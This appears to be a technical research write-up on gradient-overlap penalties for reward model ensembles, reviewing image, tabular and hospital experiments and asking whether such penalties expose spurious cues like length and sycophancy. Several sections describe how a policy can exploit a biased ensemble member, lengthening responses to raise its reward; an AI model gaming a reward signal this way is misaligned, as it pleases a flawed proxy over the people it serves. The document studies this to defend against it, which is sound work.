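$$O_{\text{embedding}} = \frac{\left|\sum_i g_i\cdot h_i\right|}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad O_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert h_i\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

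Suppose both members react only to the word "guaranteed" in a response. One member's gradient at that word is $(1,0)$, in a direction that tracks confident tone, and the other's is $(0,1)$, in a direction that tracks legal language. Their embedding overlap is 0 and their token overlap is 1. Under these formulas, a token overlap of 0 always means an embedding overlap of 0, because $|g_i\cdot h_i|$ is never larger than $\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert h_i\rVert$, so members that use disjoint tokens have orthogonal gradients.

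Like the disjointness penalty, a penalty on token overlap can be too strict, because it discourages two members from both relying on the one wrong number that makes an answer bad. A penalty on embedding overlap allows this, but it would also allow two members to rely on the same property of the word through different directions in embedding space.

Image experiments have compared models' attributions both by location and by kind of feature. The Grad-CAM penalty of Dereka and colleagues compares one value per image region, much like comparing one score per token in text. In Teney's experiments, the type of comparison depended on the layer at which the gradients were taken. The penalty compared locations when the gradients were taken at the raw pixels, but it could compare only kinds of feature when they were taken at features from a pretrained network that had already averaged over locations.

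### How much overlap is normal?

If each token in a 500-token text is represented by 4,096 numbers, the gradient has about 2 million entries. The expected squared cosine between two random vectors in $D$ dimensions is $1/D$, so a typical cosine between random vectors of this size would be about 0.0007. On tables with far fewer columns, Ross and colleagues found squared cosines of 0.8 to 1 between independently trained networks, so the penalty had a lot of overlap to reduce.

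Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model do not have random gradients, so their overlap could be far above chance but still small in absolute terms. For example, a cosine of 0.05 is about 70 times the chance level, but its square is only 0.0025. The Bradley-Terry loss of a model that guesses is 0.69, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty would barely affect training. Values of $\lambda$ that worked on tables may be much too small for text.

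Token overlap has the opposite problem, since it can be high even when the gradients are unrelated. If the entries of both gradients were independent noise of equal variance, averaging over 4,096 entries would make the lengths $\lVert g_i\rVert$ nearly equal at every token. The two members would then have nearly identical token scores, so their token overlap would be near 1 even though their embedding overlap would be near 0.

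Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. A developer would need to train some members with different seeds and no penalty, measure their overlap on the same held-out responses, and report how far the penalty lowers it. If the unpenalised members already have a cosine of 0.001, the same figure in a penalised ensemble is no evidence that the penalty worked.

### Choosing an attribution for text

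The choice of importance score matters a lot, at least for text classifiers. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial cues in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one special token determined the label; in the others, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. Classifiers trained on the altered data labelled almost every planted example correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance on them. Bastings and colleagues could therefore be confident which tokens the classifiers used, and they checked whether each attribution method ranked those tokens highest.

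The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method placed at the top of its ranking, as a range over nine combinations of dataset and cue. BERT is a transformer, the type of network that modern reward models use, and the LSTM is an older type.

| Score for each token | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
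| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |

The mean probably does badly because positive and negative entries cancel. The gradient's length worked best for BERT, which favours using it in a token penalty. But BERT processes text in both directions, whereas the standard reward model, as described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), processes it from left to right and produces its score at the final token. Given the large gap between BERT and the LSTM, the ranking may not carry over to reward models.

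Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$ to the real input $x$. The score for token $i$ is

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} r\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

If a member's score has already risen as far as one piece of evidence can take it, the ordinary gradient on that evidence may be close to zero, and a second member could use the same evidence without a penalty. Integrated gradients would pick up the earlier rise because they average the gradients along a line from a baseline to the input. However, they need $m$ gradients per member for each text, and the points along that line don't correspond to real sentences. The results also depended heavily on the baseline for BERT, while increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

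Attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others inside a transformer, would take less compute because they need no gradient. But *GRAIL* (2026), reviewing earlier work on language models, calls them an unreliable indicator of causal effect. A penalty on attention weights could therefore change them without changing the evidence the model uses to score the text.

*reward-lens* (2026) found that linear attribution failed to predict causal importance in two production reward models. This method divides the score among the network's internal components, so the result does not directly discredit input gradients. But it does give developers reason to check any attribution by editing the responses and measuring how the scores change.

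### Offsets that depend on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss ignores the offsets that hurt the minimum rule in Eisenstein's experiments. Such an offset can be any function $c(x)$ of the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Adding an offset $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes the gradient with respect to the prompt tokens by $\nabla c(x)$, which can be anything. If the penalty covers the whole text, including the prompt, training can reduce it by giving the ensemble members different offsets, without increasing the prediction loss.

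Suppose two members have identical gradients of length 1 on the response. Their offsets have orthogonal gradients of length 3 on the prompt. The dot product is $1 + 0 = 1$, and each full gradient has length $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} = \sqrt{10}$, so

$$\cos = \frac{1 + 0}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.1$$

The squared cosine is only 0.01, even though the members rank every pair of responses identically. If the offset gradients have length 1 and point in opposite directions, the dot product is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the penalty is zero.

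The remedy is to apply the penalty to the gradient of the margin, which is the score gap between two responses to the same prompt. The offset cancels in the margin, so it contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to the prompt. In the example, the prompt part of each member's margin gradient is zero and the response parts are identical. The cosine is therefore 1, so the offset no longer lowers the penalty.

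Leaving the prompt out of the penalty would also remove the offset, but it would discard useful information. A good reward model's score depends on whether the response answers the question, so changing the prompt can change which response is better. The margin gradient keeps this information. For a toy reward $r = x\cdot y$, which measures how well a response vector $y$ matches a prompt vector $x$, the margin's gradient with respect to the prompt is $y^+ - y^-$. Computing the margin requires two responses to each prompt but no label.

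*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes the same freedom in classifiers. A multi-class classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same function of the input to every raw score can therefore change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the predictions, the loss or the gradient of the loss. The original form of local independence training avoided this problem because it used log-odds, which are already a difference between the scores of two classes, just as the margin is a difference between the scores of two responses.

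*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this freedom to alter an image classifier. The altered network made the same predictions as the original, but Grad-CAM maps computed from its raw scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Existing reward models seem to have large offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts instead of between responses to the same prompt. The share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. These models were trained without an overlap penalty, which would favor making the offsets' gradients larger and more different.

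However, the margin does not remove every offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the Bradley-Terry loss also ignores an offset that the model computes from features that responses to a prompt share. For example, a member might add two points to any response about cooking. Both responses to a cooking question would gain two points, so the margin would stay the same. But the gradient with respect to one response measures the effect of changing that response alone, so it includes the member's sensitivity to cooking words. Two members could differ in this sensitivity and still agree on every pair that occurs in practice.

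This possibility is realistic. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, every model's scores still clustered substantially by the original prompt, so the models must have been picking up something from the responses. A regression loss on ratings would penalise such offsets, as would the extra term Eisenstein and colleagues used to pull the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. But both act on the offset's size at the training examples, and its slope can be steep even where its size is zero.

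### Shared backbones, heads and adapters

A typical reward model computes its score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state that the network, or backbone, produces at the end of the text, and $w$ is a single vector called the reward head (Liu, Bo and colleagues, *HARVE*, 2026). The ensemble that needs the least compute shares one backbone and gives each member its own head. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten heads on a partly trained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

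With this design, a penalty on gradients at $h$ compares the heads' weight vectors, which are the same for every text. It cannot direct the members to different words, because $h$ combines the whole text into one vector. The heads can also be orthogonal while the members respond almost identically to the input. The gradient at the embeddings is $J^\top w$, where $J$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to the embeddings and is the same for every member. Suppose the heads are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the backbone makes the first feature ten times as sensitive to the input as the second. The gradients at the embeddings are then proportional to $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and their cosine is $99/101$, or 0.98. A penalty at the embeddings would detect this overlap, but a trainable backbone could also respond to the penalty by storing the same information twice.

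Two heads on the same backbone could still differ considerably in which kinds of reward hacking they are vulnerable to. Liu and colleagues removed the directions associated with known kinds of reward hacking from the heads of eight open reward models, without changing the backbones. On those kinds, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response to the hacked one rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. But Liu and colleagues found the right directions using examples of hacked responses, which an overlap penalty does not use.

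Separate LoRA adapters give the penalty more ways to make the members differ, because each member can process the text differently. The frozen embedding table keeps their gradients comparable. *UMM-RM* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, reports that ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. However, the usual LoRA initialisation sets $B$ to zero, so the members need different initial heads. Otherwise they would start as exact copies, which the penalty cannot separate.

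Fine-tuning every layer of each member separately removes the constraint of a frozen backbone, but the members' common starting point still matters. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles this way, giving each member a new final layer and a different random weighting of the data. The members' disagreement correlated only weakly with their errors, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Adding more members of the same kind would not remove a shared bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, when members share a bias, a policy trained on a growing ensemble converges to the policy that suits the biased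 average.

Pretraining each member separately produced the best ensembles in Eisenstein's experiments, but it makes the penalty harder to apply. Each pretrained model has its own embedding space, so the entries of one member's gradient don't correspond to those of another's, and the cosine similarity between the gradients is meaningless. If the models divide text into the same tokens, a developer could still penalise overlap in which tokens they rely on.

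## Does the penalty make models use evidence they would otherwise ignore?

Gradient penalties have made classifiers use evidence that ordinary training ignores. The clearest case involves artificial images in which four separate cues each predict the label. The gains on photographs and tabular data were smaller, and their cause is less clear. The experiments below date from 2019 to 2023, and all of them used image or tabular classifiers rather than reward models.

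### Images with four cues

Networks trained on Shah and colleagues' two-part images ignored the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly. Ordinary training can even produce networks that ignore better evidence than the evidence they use. In one of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the simplest feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the more complex features allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simplest feature and scored about 95%.

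In 2021 Teney and colleagues extended these images to collages of four tiles showing a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles match the label. One class always has a digit 0, a house number 0, a pullover and a car, and the other has a digit 1, a house number 1, a coat and a truck. Each of the four test sets keeps one tile matched to the label and randomises the other three. A model that relies only on the digit will score well on the digit test and about 50% (chance) on the other three.

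The classifiers were networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, and the penalty was the plain dot product of their gradients with respect to the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test. For the upper bounds, Teney and colleagues trained the same kind of network on collages in which only one tile predicted the label. Dropout, an older technique, hides random pixels during training.

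| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models with dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| 8 models with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

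The 32 ordinary models had different random seeds, but all of them used only the digit. With the penalty, the best of 32 models closed about 80% of the gap between chance and the upper bound on house numbers, 70% on clothing and 59% on vehicles. Luck cannot explain these results, because each test set has 10,240 collages and the best of 32 models guessing at random would score only about 51%.

The models also specialised. The best model on house numbers scored about 51% on the digit and vehicle tests, and the best model on digits scored about 50% on house numbers and vehicles. The separation was imperfect, since the best model on vehicles also scored 56% on clothing. The dot-product penalty mostly produced disjoint attributions here, although it does not require them.

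The number of models the method needed limits what the experiment implies for reward models. Even with the penalty, more models used the digit and clothing tiles than used the other two tiles, so it took a large collection to cover the hardest cue. With eight models, the best score on vehicles was only 55.8%. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) acknowledge in *Predicting is not Understanding* that the method needed a very large number of models. The reward model ensembles that Coste and Eisenstein tested had five members.

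The second is that each tile always occupied the same quarter of the image. The penalty compared gradients pixel by pixel, so two models could satisfy it by using different quarters. Few real cues have such fixed, separate positions. A person and the background can appear anywhere in a photograph, and the length of a response is not located in any particular word.

### Photographs

Teney and colleagues also tried the penalty on two image benchmarks. In Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), a model classifies pictures into six activities. The training pictures show each activity in a typical place, such as climbing on rock, and the test pictures show it somewhere else, such as climbing on ice. A model that relies on the background should do badly on the test. PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. A model trains on three styles and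 is tested on the fourth.

For both benchmarks, 64 small classifiers shared the features of a pretrained network. The table compares collections trained with and without the penalty. The "best member" is the classifier with the highest accuracy on the test data. This oracle selection assumes a perfect way to choose a member. The "plain ensemble" adds up the scores of all 64 members.

| Test | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
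|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Average member | 62.0% | 64.4% |
| BAR | Plain ensemble | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| BAR | Best member | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| PACS, art | Average member | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| PACS, art | Plain ensemble | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| PACS, art | Best member | 85.7% | 86.8% |
| PACS, mean of four styles | Average member | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, mean of four styles | Plain ensemble | 82.0% | 82.5% |
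| PACS, mean of four styles | Best member | 82.9% | 84.2% |

Reward model ensembles normally combine all their members, so the plain ensemble is the closer comparison. It gained three points on BAR, nothing on art, and half a point across the four PACS styles.

On BAR, unlike on the collages, the whole collection improved together, with the average rising by 2.4 points and the best member by 2.2. If the penalty had led a few members to a better cue, the best member should have pulled further ahead of the average. Teney and colleagues attribute the gains to simplicity bias, since any push away from the simplest models leads to more complex ones, which happen to do better on BAR. They add that the method does not always have this benefit.

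Another possible cause is that the dot-product penalty also favours smaller gradients. Teney and colleagues tested this by penalising the size of each model's gradient without comparing the models. On BAR, the best member then scored 67.0% and the plain ensemble 64.5%. Penalising the size of the models' raw scores instead gave 67.0% and 65.2%. The overlap penalty's best member scored 67.1%, but results varied by several tenths of a point between runs, so it was no better than these alternatives. Its plain ensemble was about one point better, which is the main sign that comparing the models helped.

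On PACS, by contrast, the overlap penalty did widen the range of accuracy on art, the unfamiliar style, producing both better and worse models. Its best member reached 86.8%, compared with 85.8% for penalising gradient size. Penalising gradient size raised the average member's accuracy on art as much as the overlap penalty did, and it gave a slightly better plain ensemble, at 85.1%.

The best member's score is likely to be too high, because it is the highest of 64 noisy scores. Teney and colleagues checked for this by testing each collection's best model on PACS art on a separate dataset, VLCS, where it had to detect horses and people. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The model from the ordinary collection scored 74.6%, and the model from the penalised collection scored 79.7%. This suggests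 that the model selected from the penalised collection did generalise better. Penalising gradient size did not produce the same gain.

For BAR, Teney and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose the strength of every penalty, because they found no reliable way to choose it without shifted data. For PACS, they used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the shared network. The comparisons are still reasonably fair, since the baselines had the same advantages, but a developer without labelled shifted data should expect smaller gains.

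### Tables and hospital records

Ross and colleagues evaluated LIT, the squared-cosine penalty, by the accuracy of the whole ensemble, so their results do not depend on oracle selection. They first trained pairs of networks on two-dimensional datasets with gaps between clusters of points, where several boundaries could separate the classes perfectly. Networks that differed only by seed learned nearly identical boundaries. With the penalty, the boundaries differed clearly even when $\lambda$ was very small, and accuracy barely fell on most of the datasets.

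They then split each of five standard tabular datasets in two ways. One split was random. For the other, the "extrapolation" split, they standardised the features, trained on the half of the examples closest to the origin and tested on examples from the outer half. The table shows AUC on the extrapolation split, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the average correlation between members' errors.

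| Dataset | AUC, seeds only | AUC, best other method | AUC, LIT | Error correlation, seeds only | Error correlation, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

LIT clearly helped on two of the five datasets. On the random splits, its largest gain over ensembles whose members differed only by seed was 0.03. The sonar result shows that making errors less correlated doesn't always improve an ensemble. The correlation halved but the AUC stayed the same, probably because the individual members became less accurate, which cancelled the benefit of combining them.

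The extrapolation results have a weakness similar to BAR's. Ross and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the number of members using validation examples from the outer half of the data, so they had already used shifted data to make the choice. The AUC scores also don't measure which features the members used, so the gains could come from members extrapolating differently from the same features.

Ross and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics, using records of more than a million patient visits. They trained some ensembles on the full data and others on only 1,000 cases.

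| Method | AUC, 1,000 cases | AUC, full data |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 0.684 | 0.750 |
| Bagging (random resampling of the data) | 0.690 | 0.751 |
| AdaBoost (each member focuses on earlier errors) | 0.678 | 0.752 |
| Amended cross-entropy (rewards different predictions) | 0.684 | 0.750 |
| Negative correlation learning (rewards different predictions) | 0.697 | 0.753 |
| LIT | 0.711 | 0.750 |

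With 1,000 training cases, LIT closed about 40% of the gap between an ordinary ensemble trained on that small sample and one trained on the full dataset. The correlation between members' errors fell from 0.8 to 0.1. In five-member ensembles, the members' gradients differed, but their average resembled the gradients of a model trained on the full dataset. This suggests that the members guessed differently where the small sample was ambiguous, and that their average guess came closer to what more data would have shown.

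The penalty gave no gain with the full data. Validation usually selected $\lambda = 0.0001$, the weakest penalty available. Even this reduced the measured overlap (average squared cosine) from 0.9 to 0.3, but the correlation between members' errors fell only from 0.9 to 0.8.

Ross and colleagues also showed the gradients of two-member ensembles to two intensive-care clinicians. High blood urea nitrogen and high creatinine are both signs of kidney failure, but ordinary networks associated the first with a higher risk of death and the second with a somewhat lower risk, which confused the clinicians. In the LIT ensemble, one member associated high creatinine with a higher risk, and the two members roughly divided the other main features between them. The clinicians found these models more sensible, and the difference between the two members showed that the two blood measures carried overlapping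 information.

A simplified example shows how the odd sign could arise. Suppose the two standardised measures were always equal. A model with weights of 2 on urea nitrogen and −1 on creatinine would then make the same predictions as a model with a weight of 1 on either measure alone, so the data would give no reason to prefer one set of weights. The penalty would favour $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ over two copies of $(2,-1)$, but $(2,-1)$ and $(1,2)$ would satisfy it equally well because they are also orthogonal. The penalty can therefore separate correlated measures into sensible models, but it does not guarantee this.

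The hospital study is the best evidence outside artificial images that a penalty can reveal information that ordinary training obscures. But it relies on the judgement of two clinicians, and the two separated measures were signs of the same condition.

### Removing the first model's evidence

An overlap penalty discourages a second model from using the first model's evidence but does not prevent it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues tried a stricter method, OrthoP, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). They trained one network, found the few directions in the input space that determined its predictions, and trained a second network on the same data with those directions removed. The second network's input was $P_\perp x$ instead of $x$, where $P_\perp$ is the projection onto the subspace orthogonal to those directions.

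To check that they had found the directions the first network relies on, the researchers combined two inputs as $Px^{(1)} + P_\perp x^{(2)}$. If the network relies only on the directions in $P$, it should classify this mixture as it classifies $x^{(1)}$. On a two-class set of photographs, a single direction out of 2,048 was almost enough to determine the network's prediction. Its prediction for the mixture differed from its prediction for $x^{(1)}$ in 6% of cases and from its prediction for $x^{(2)}$ in 47%, which is close to chance.

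Morwani and colleagues also prove that a network will ignore good evidence for a restricted class of data. The features must be statistically independent once the label is known. One feature, $x_1$, must separate the two classes with a single threshold, and the smallest distance $\gamma$ from that threshold to any example must be at least 1. None of the other features can separate the classes with a single threshold, but at least one must be able to do so perfectly with a more complex rule. Under some further technical conditions, if training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it converges to

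$$f(x) = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}\Big[\max(0,\,1+\gamma x_1) - \max(0,\,1-\gamma x_1)\Big]$$

This function depends only on $x_1$, no matter how many other features predict the label. OrthoP would then remove $x_1$, so the second network could use only the other features, which by assumption are enough to classify perfectly.

The independence condition is hard to satisfy. Urea nitrogen and creatinine would violate it, because both rise with kidney failure, both in patients who survive and in those who die. In preference data, length and supporting detail would probably violate it too, since longer responses tend to contain more detail whether or not annotators prefer them. The proof also depends on removing directions outright, so it gives no guarantee for a gradient penalty.

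Morwani and colleagues' experiments did not require these conditions. They trained small networks on the features of a pretrained image model and compared three ways to get a second network: retraining with a new seed, Teney's gradient penalty and OrthoP. For each pair, they took the network that made fewer mistakes and measured the percentage of its mistakes that the other did not share. They used datasets including Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, and Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds against land and water backgrounds.

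| Dataset | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, OrthoP second network | Unshared mistakes, new seed | Unshared mistakes, gradient penalty | Unshared mistakes, OrthoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 2 classes | 93.4% | 91.4% | 3.9% | 17.9% | 21.2% |
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 79.7% | 71.9% | 6.6% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 89.9% | 2.9% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Digit and photograph | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
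| ImageNet | 72.0% | 69.6% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 12.3% |

On four of the five datasets, the second network was within about 2.5 points of the first, so the directions that the first network ignored contained nearly enough information to do the task. But the two networks shared at least 79% of their mistakes on every dataset. One reason may be that some images are hard to classify from any evidence. The second network may also have found traces of the same evidence in the remaining directions. On ImageNet, the network trained with the gradient penalty shared more mistakes with the first network than a network retrained with a new seed did.

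If the image results carry over to reward models, making members rely on different directions would change their errors much less than the change in their gradients might suggest.

The Waterbirds result also does not show whether the second network switched from the background to the bird. Most training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land, and Morwani and colleagues weighted the test groups in the same proportions, so a network that used only the background would still score well. They found that combining the first network with the OrthoP network made predictions more robust to random noise than combining two ordinary networks, but a model can be robust to noise and still rely on a misleading background.

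### Choosing among the cues

The penalty helped most when the training data did not establish which cue a model should use. In the hospital study, a million cases largely established this, and the benefit disappeared. More data would not have helped with the collages, because all four tiles matched the label in every training example. A penalty can reveal other ways to predict the label there, but not which one the developer wants.

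In BAR, for example, the training pictures pair each activity with a place, so the same pictures and labels could train a model to recognise places. Teney and colleagues therefore treat selecting a model as a separate step that needs outside information. They suggest getting it from a small labelled set drawn from a shifted distribution, from pairs of examples that differ only in the relevant property, or from an expert who inspects which parts of the input each model uses.

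High accuracy on ordinary validation data does not show that a model uses the right evidence, as Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad also stress. A spurious cue can be easier to detect than the right one. If most photographs of birds in a dataset have a blue sky, a model that looks for blue may be more accurate on that dataset than one that looks for a bird's shape. In the collages, a model that used only the vehicle would be much less accurate than one that used only the digit, so a developer who wanted a vehicle classifier but selected models by validation accuracy would choose the digit model.

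Combining all the members avoids having to choose between them but does not remove the influence of the spurious cue. More of the penalised collage models used the digit than the vehicle, and they used it more accurately, so their combined score would still depend more on the digit.

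## Would the penalty expose spurious cues in a reward model?

An overlap penalty would expose a spurious cue only if each step of this argument holds:

1. The cue and real quality both predict the preference labels, and each does so without the other.
2. The penalty leads some members to rely on the cue and others on quality.
3. Those members disagree about responses that have the cue but lack the quality.
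4. Someone notices the disagreement and knows which member to trust, or the rule for combining the scores makes that knowledge unnecessary.

In Teney and colleagues' collages, every tile predicted the label perfectly, and the test labels showed which tile each model used. Human preference data has neither advantage. No published experiment has tested the whole argument on reward models, but there is evidence about each step.

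### Which cues do reward models use?

Current reward models still respond to many spurious cues. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To measure length bias, they compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct solutions of two lengths, averaging 171 and 477 words. A model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution equally often at both lengths, and none of the five did. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, favoured long solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

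Other cues pushed all five models in the same direction. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also took questions that a model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer from the user. The models then preferred the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

An ensemble of these five models would therefore disagree about length but agree in giving lower scores to cautious answers. Its disagreement would reveal the length bias without any penalty. The models do not yet disagree on cues like overconfidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), so a penalty would have to create that disagreement.

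Spurious cues are difficult to expose this way if the annotators caused the bias. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers blamed annotators under time pressure, who had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. When the labels themselves favour copying, an ensemble member that ignores copying predicts them less well, so the prediction loss pushes it back toward relying on that cue.

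Even a cue that annotators do not value can be hard to separate from quality if neither predicts the labels perfectly. Suppose that quality and a cue each match the label in 70% of pairs, and that their errors are independent. A member that uses only one can reach a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.61, while a member that uses both can reach 0.54 because it can be more confident when the two agree. Training therefore favours using both, and the penalty has to outweigh that advantage. Using both had no such advantage on the collages, where the digit alone was enough for near-perfect accuracy.

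Sycophancy is a further problem because agreeing with the user is a good sign when the user is right. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in each model's internal representation that tracked agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. Their method could only remove linear directions from a trained model, so ensemble members trained with a penalty might still separate the two kinds of agreement better. But the result suggests that a penalty could not cleanly separate some cues from quality.

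### What disagreement measures

Suppose the penalty does make members rely on different evidence. How much would their disagreement reveal? Afrin and Shihab answer this by splitting each member's score into three parts:

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, $b_j$ is an offset that depends only on the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that depends on the response. In the simplest case, each error is the sum of a common-mode part $c$, which is the same for all members, and a private part $u_j$, which is independent of the others and has the same variance for each member. If the members also have the same offset for each prompt, then for $k$ members

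$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. The common-mode error $c$ does not appear in the second formula at all.

If the four members of an ensemble each have an error variance of 1, and 80% of that variance is common to all of them, the error of their mean has a variance of 0.85 and their disagreement is only 0.15. If only 20% is common, the error of the mean has a variance of 0.40 and the disagreement is 0.60. The first ensemble is more dangerous to optimise against, even though its members disagree less. Real ensembles may resemble it. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, averaging four existing evaluators reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

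An overlap penalty that worked would move a spurious cue from the common-mode error, which all members share, into their private errors, where it would show up as disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find a cue that all members still share. If every member gives a response a 7, its quality may be 7 with no error, or 4 with a shared error of 3. Low disagreement after training with the penalty therefore cannot show that the ensemble is free of spurious cues.

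Finding common-mode error, which all the members share, requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answer or a separate evaluator. But random error in that measure looks exactly like common-mode error, because the same noise enters every comparison. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families for this purpose. The evaluators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need reward models.

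High disagreement can also mislead, because ensemble members can rank every pair of responses identically and still have different prompt offsets. A developer should therefore measure disagreement on the score gap between two responses to the same prompt.

The weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found between disagreement and error rose only from 0.25 with 3 ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. Their test was also lenient, because they treated the predictions of one reward model, trained on all their human comparisons, as the truth. Any bias that model had learned from the annotators therefore didn't count as error. They trained the members without an overlap penalty, and adding one might have strengthened the correlation by making the members less alike.

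### How to combine the scores

In reinforcement learning, a reward model may score millions of responses, so no one can inspect every disagreement between ensemble members. The rule that combines the members' scores then determines how much a spurious cue affects the reward.

Suppose four members score a response at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and only the lowest-scoring member rewards length. As the policy makes the response longer, the mean rises by a quarter of that member's gain, but the minimum stops rising at 3 because another member then has the lowest score.

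The mean therefore dilutes the cue without limiting it. The policy that maximises a reward $R$ with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose a single reward model adds $w$ points for each extra word, and the lengths of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. If nothing else in the reward depends on length, optimisation lengthens responses by an average of $ws^2/\lambda$ words. If only one of four ensemble members rewards length this way, averaging the four rewards reduces the increase to $ws^2/(4\lambda)$. A developer who then cut $\lambda$ to a quarter of its value, to gain more from the other members, would bring back the full increase.

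Adding members does not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that when $n$ members are drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, the policy converges to the one that suits the members' average, and the remaining gap in true quality shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. That average can be biased even if most members are not. If a quarter of all training runs produced a model that rewarded length, a very large ensemble would still reward length at a quarter of the strength. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to members trained jointly with a penalty, because they are not independent, but a bias in some of them would still carry into the average in the same way.

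Taking the minimum score has a different weakness. Suppose one ensemble member measures only quality and gives a response a 5, while another measures only length and gives it a 2. The minimum is 2, and the policy can raise it only by adding words until the length score catches up, not by improving quality. Beyond that point, length alone gains nothing, but the policy still has to reach a certain length. That length depends partly on the arbitrary offsets in Bradley-Terry scores.

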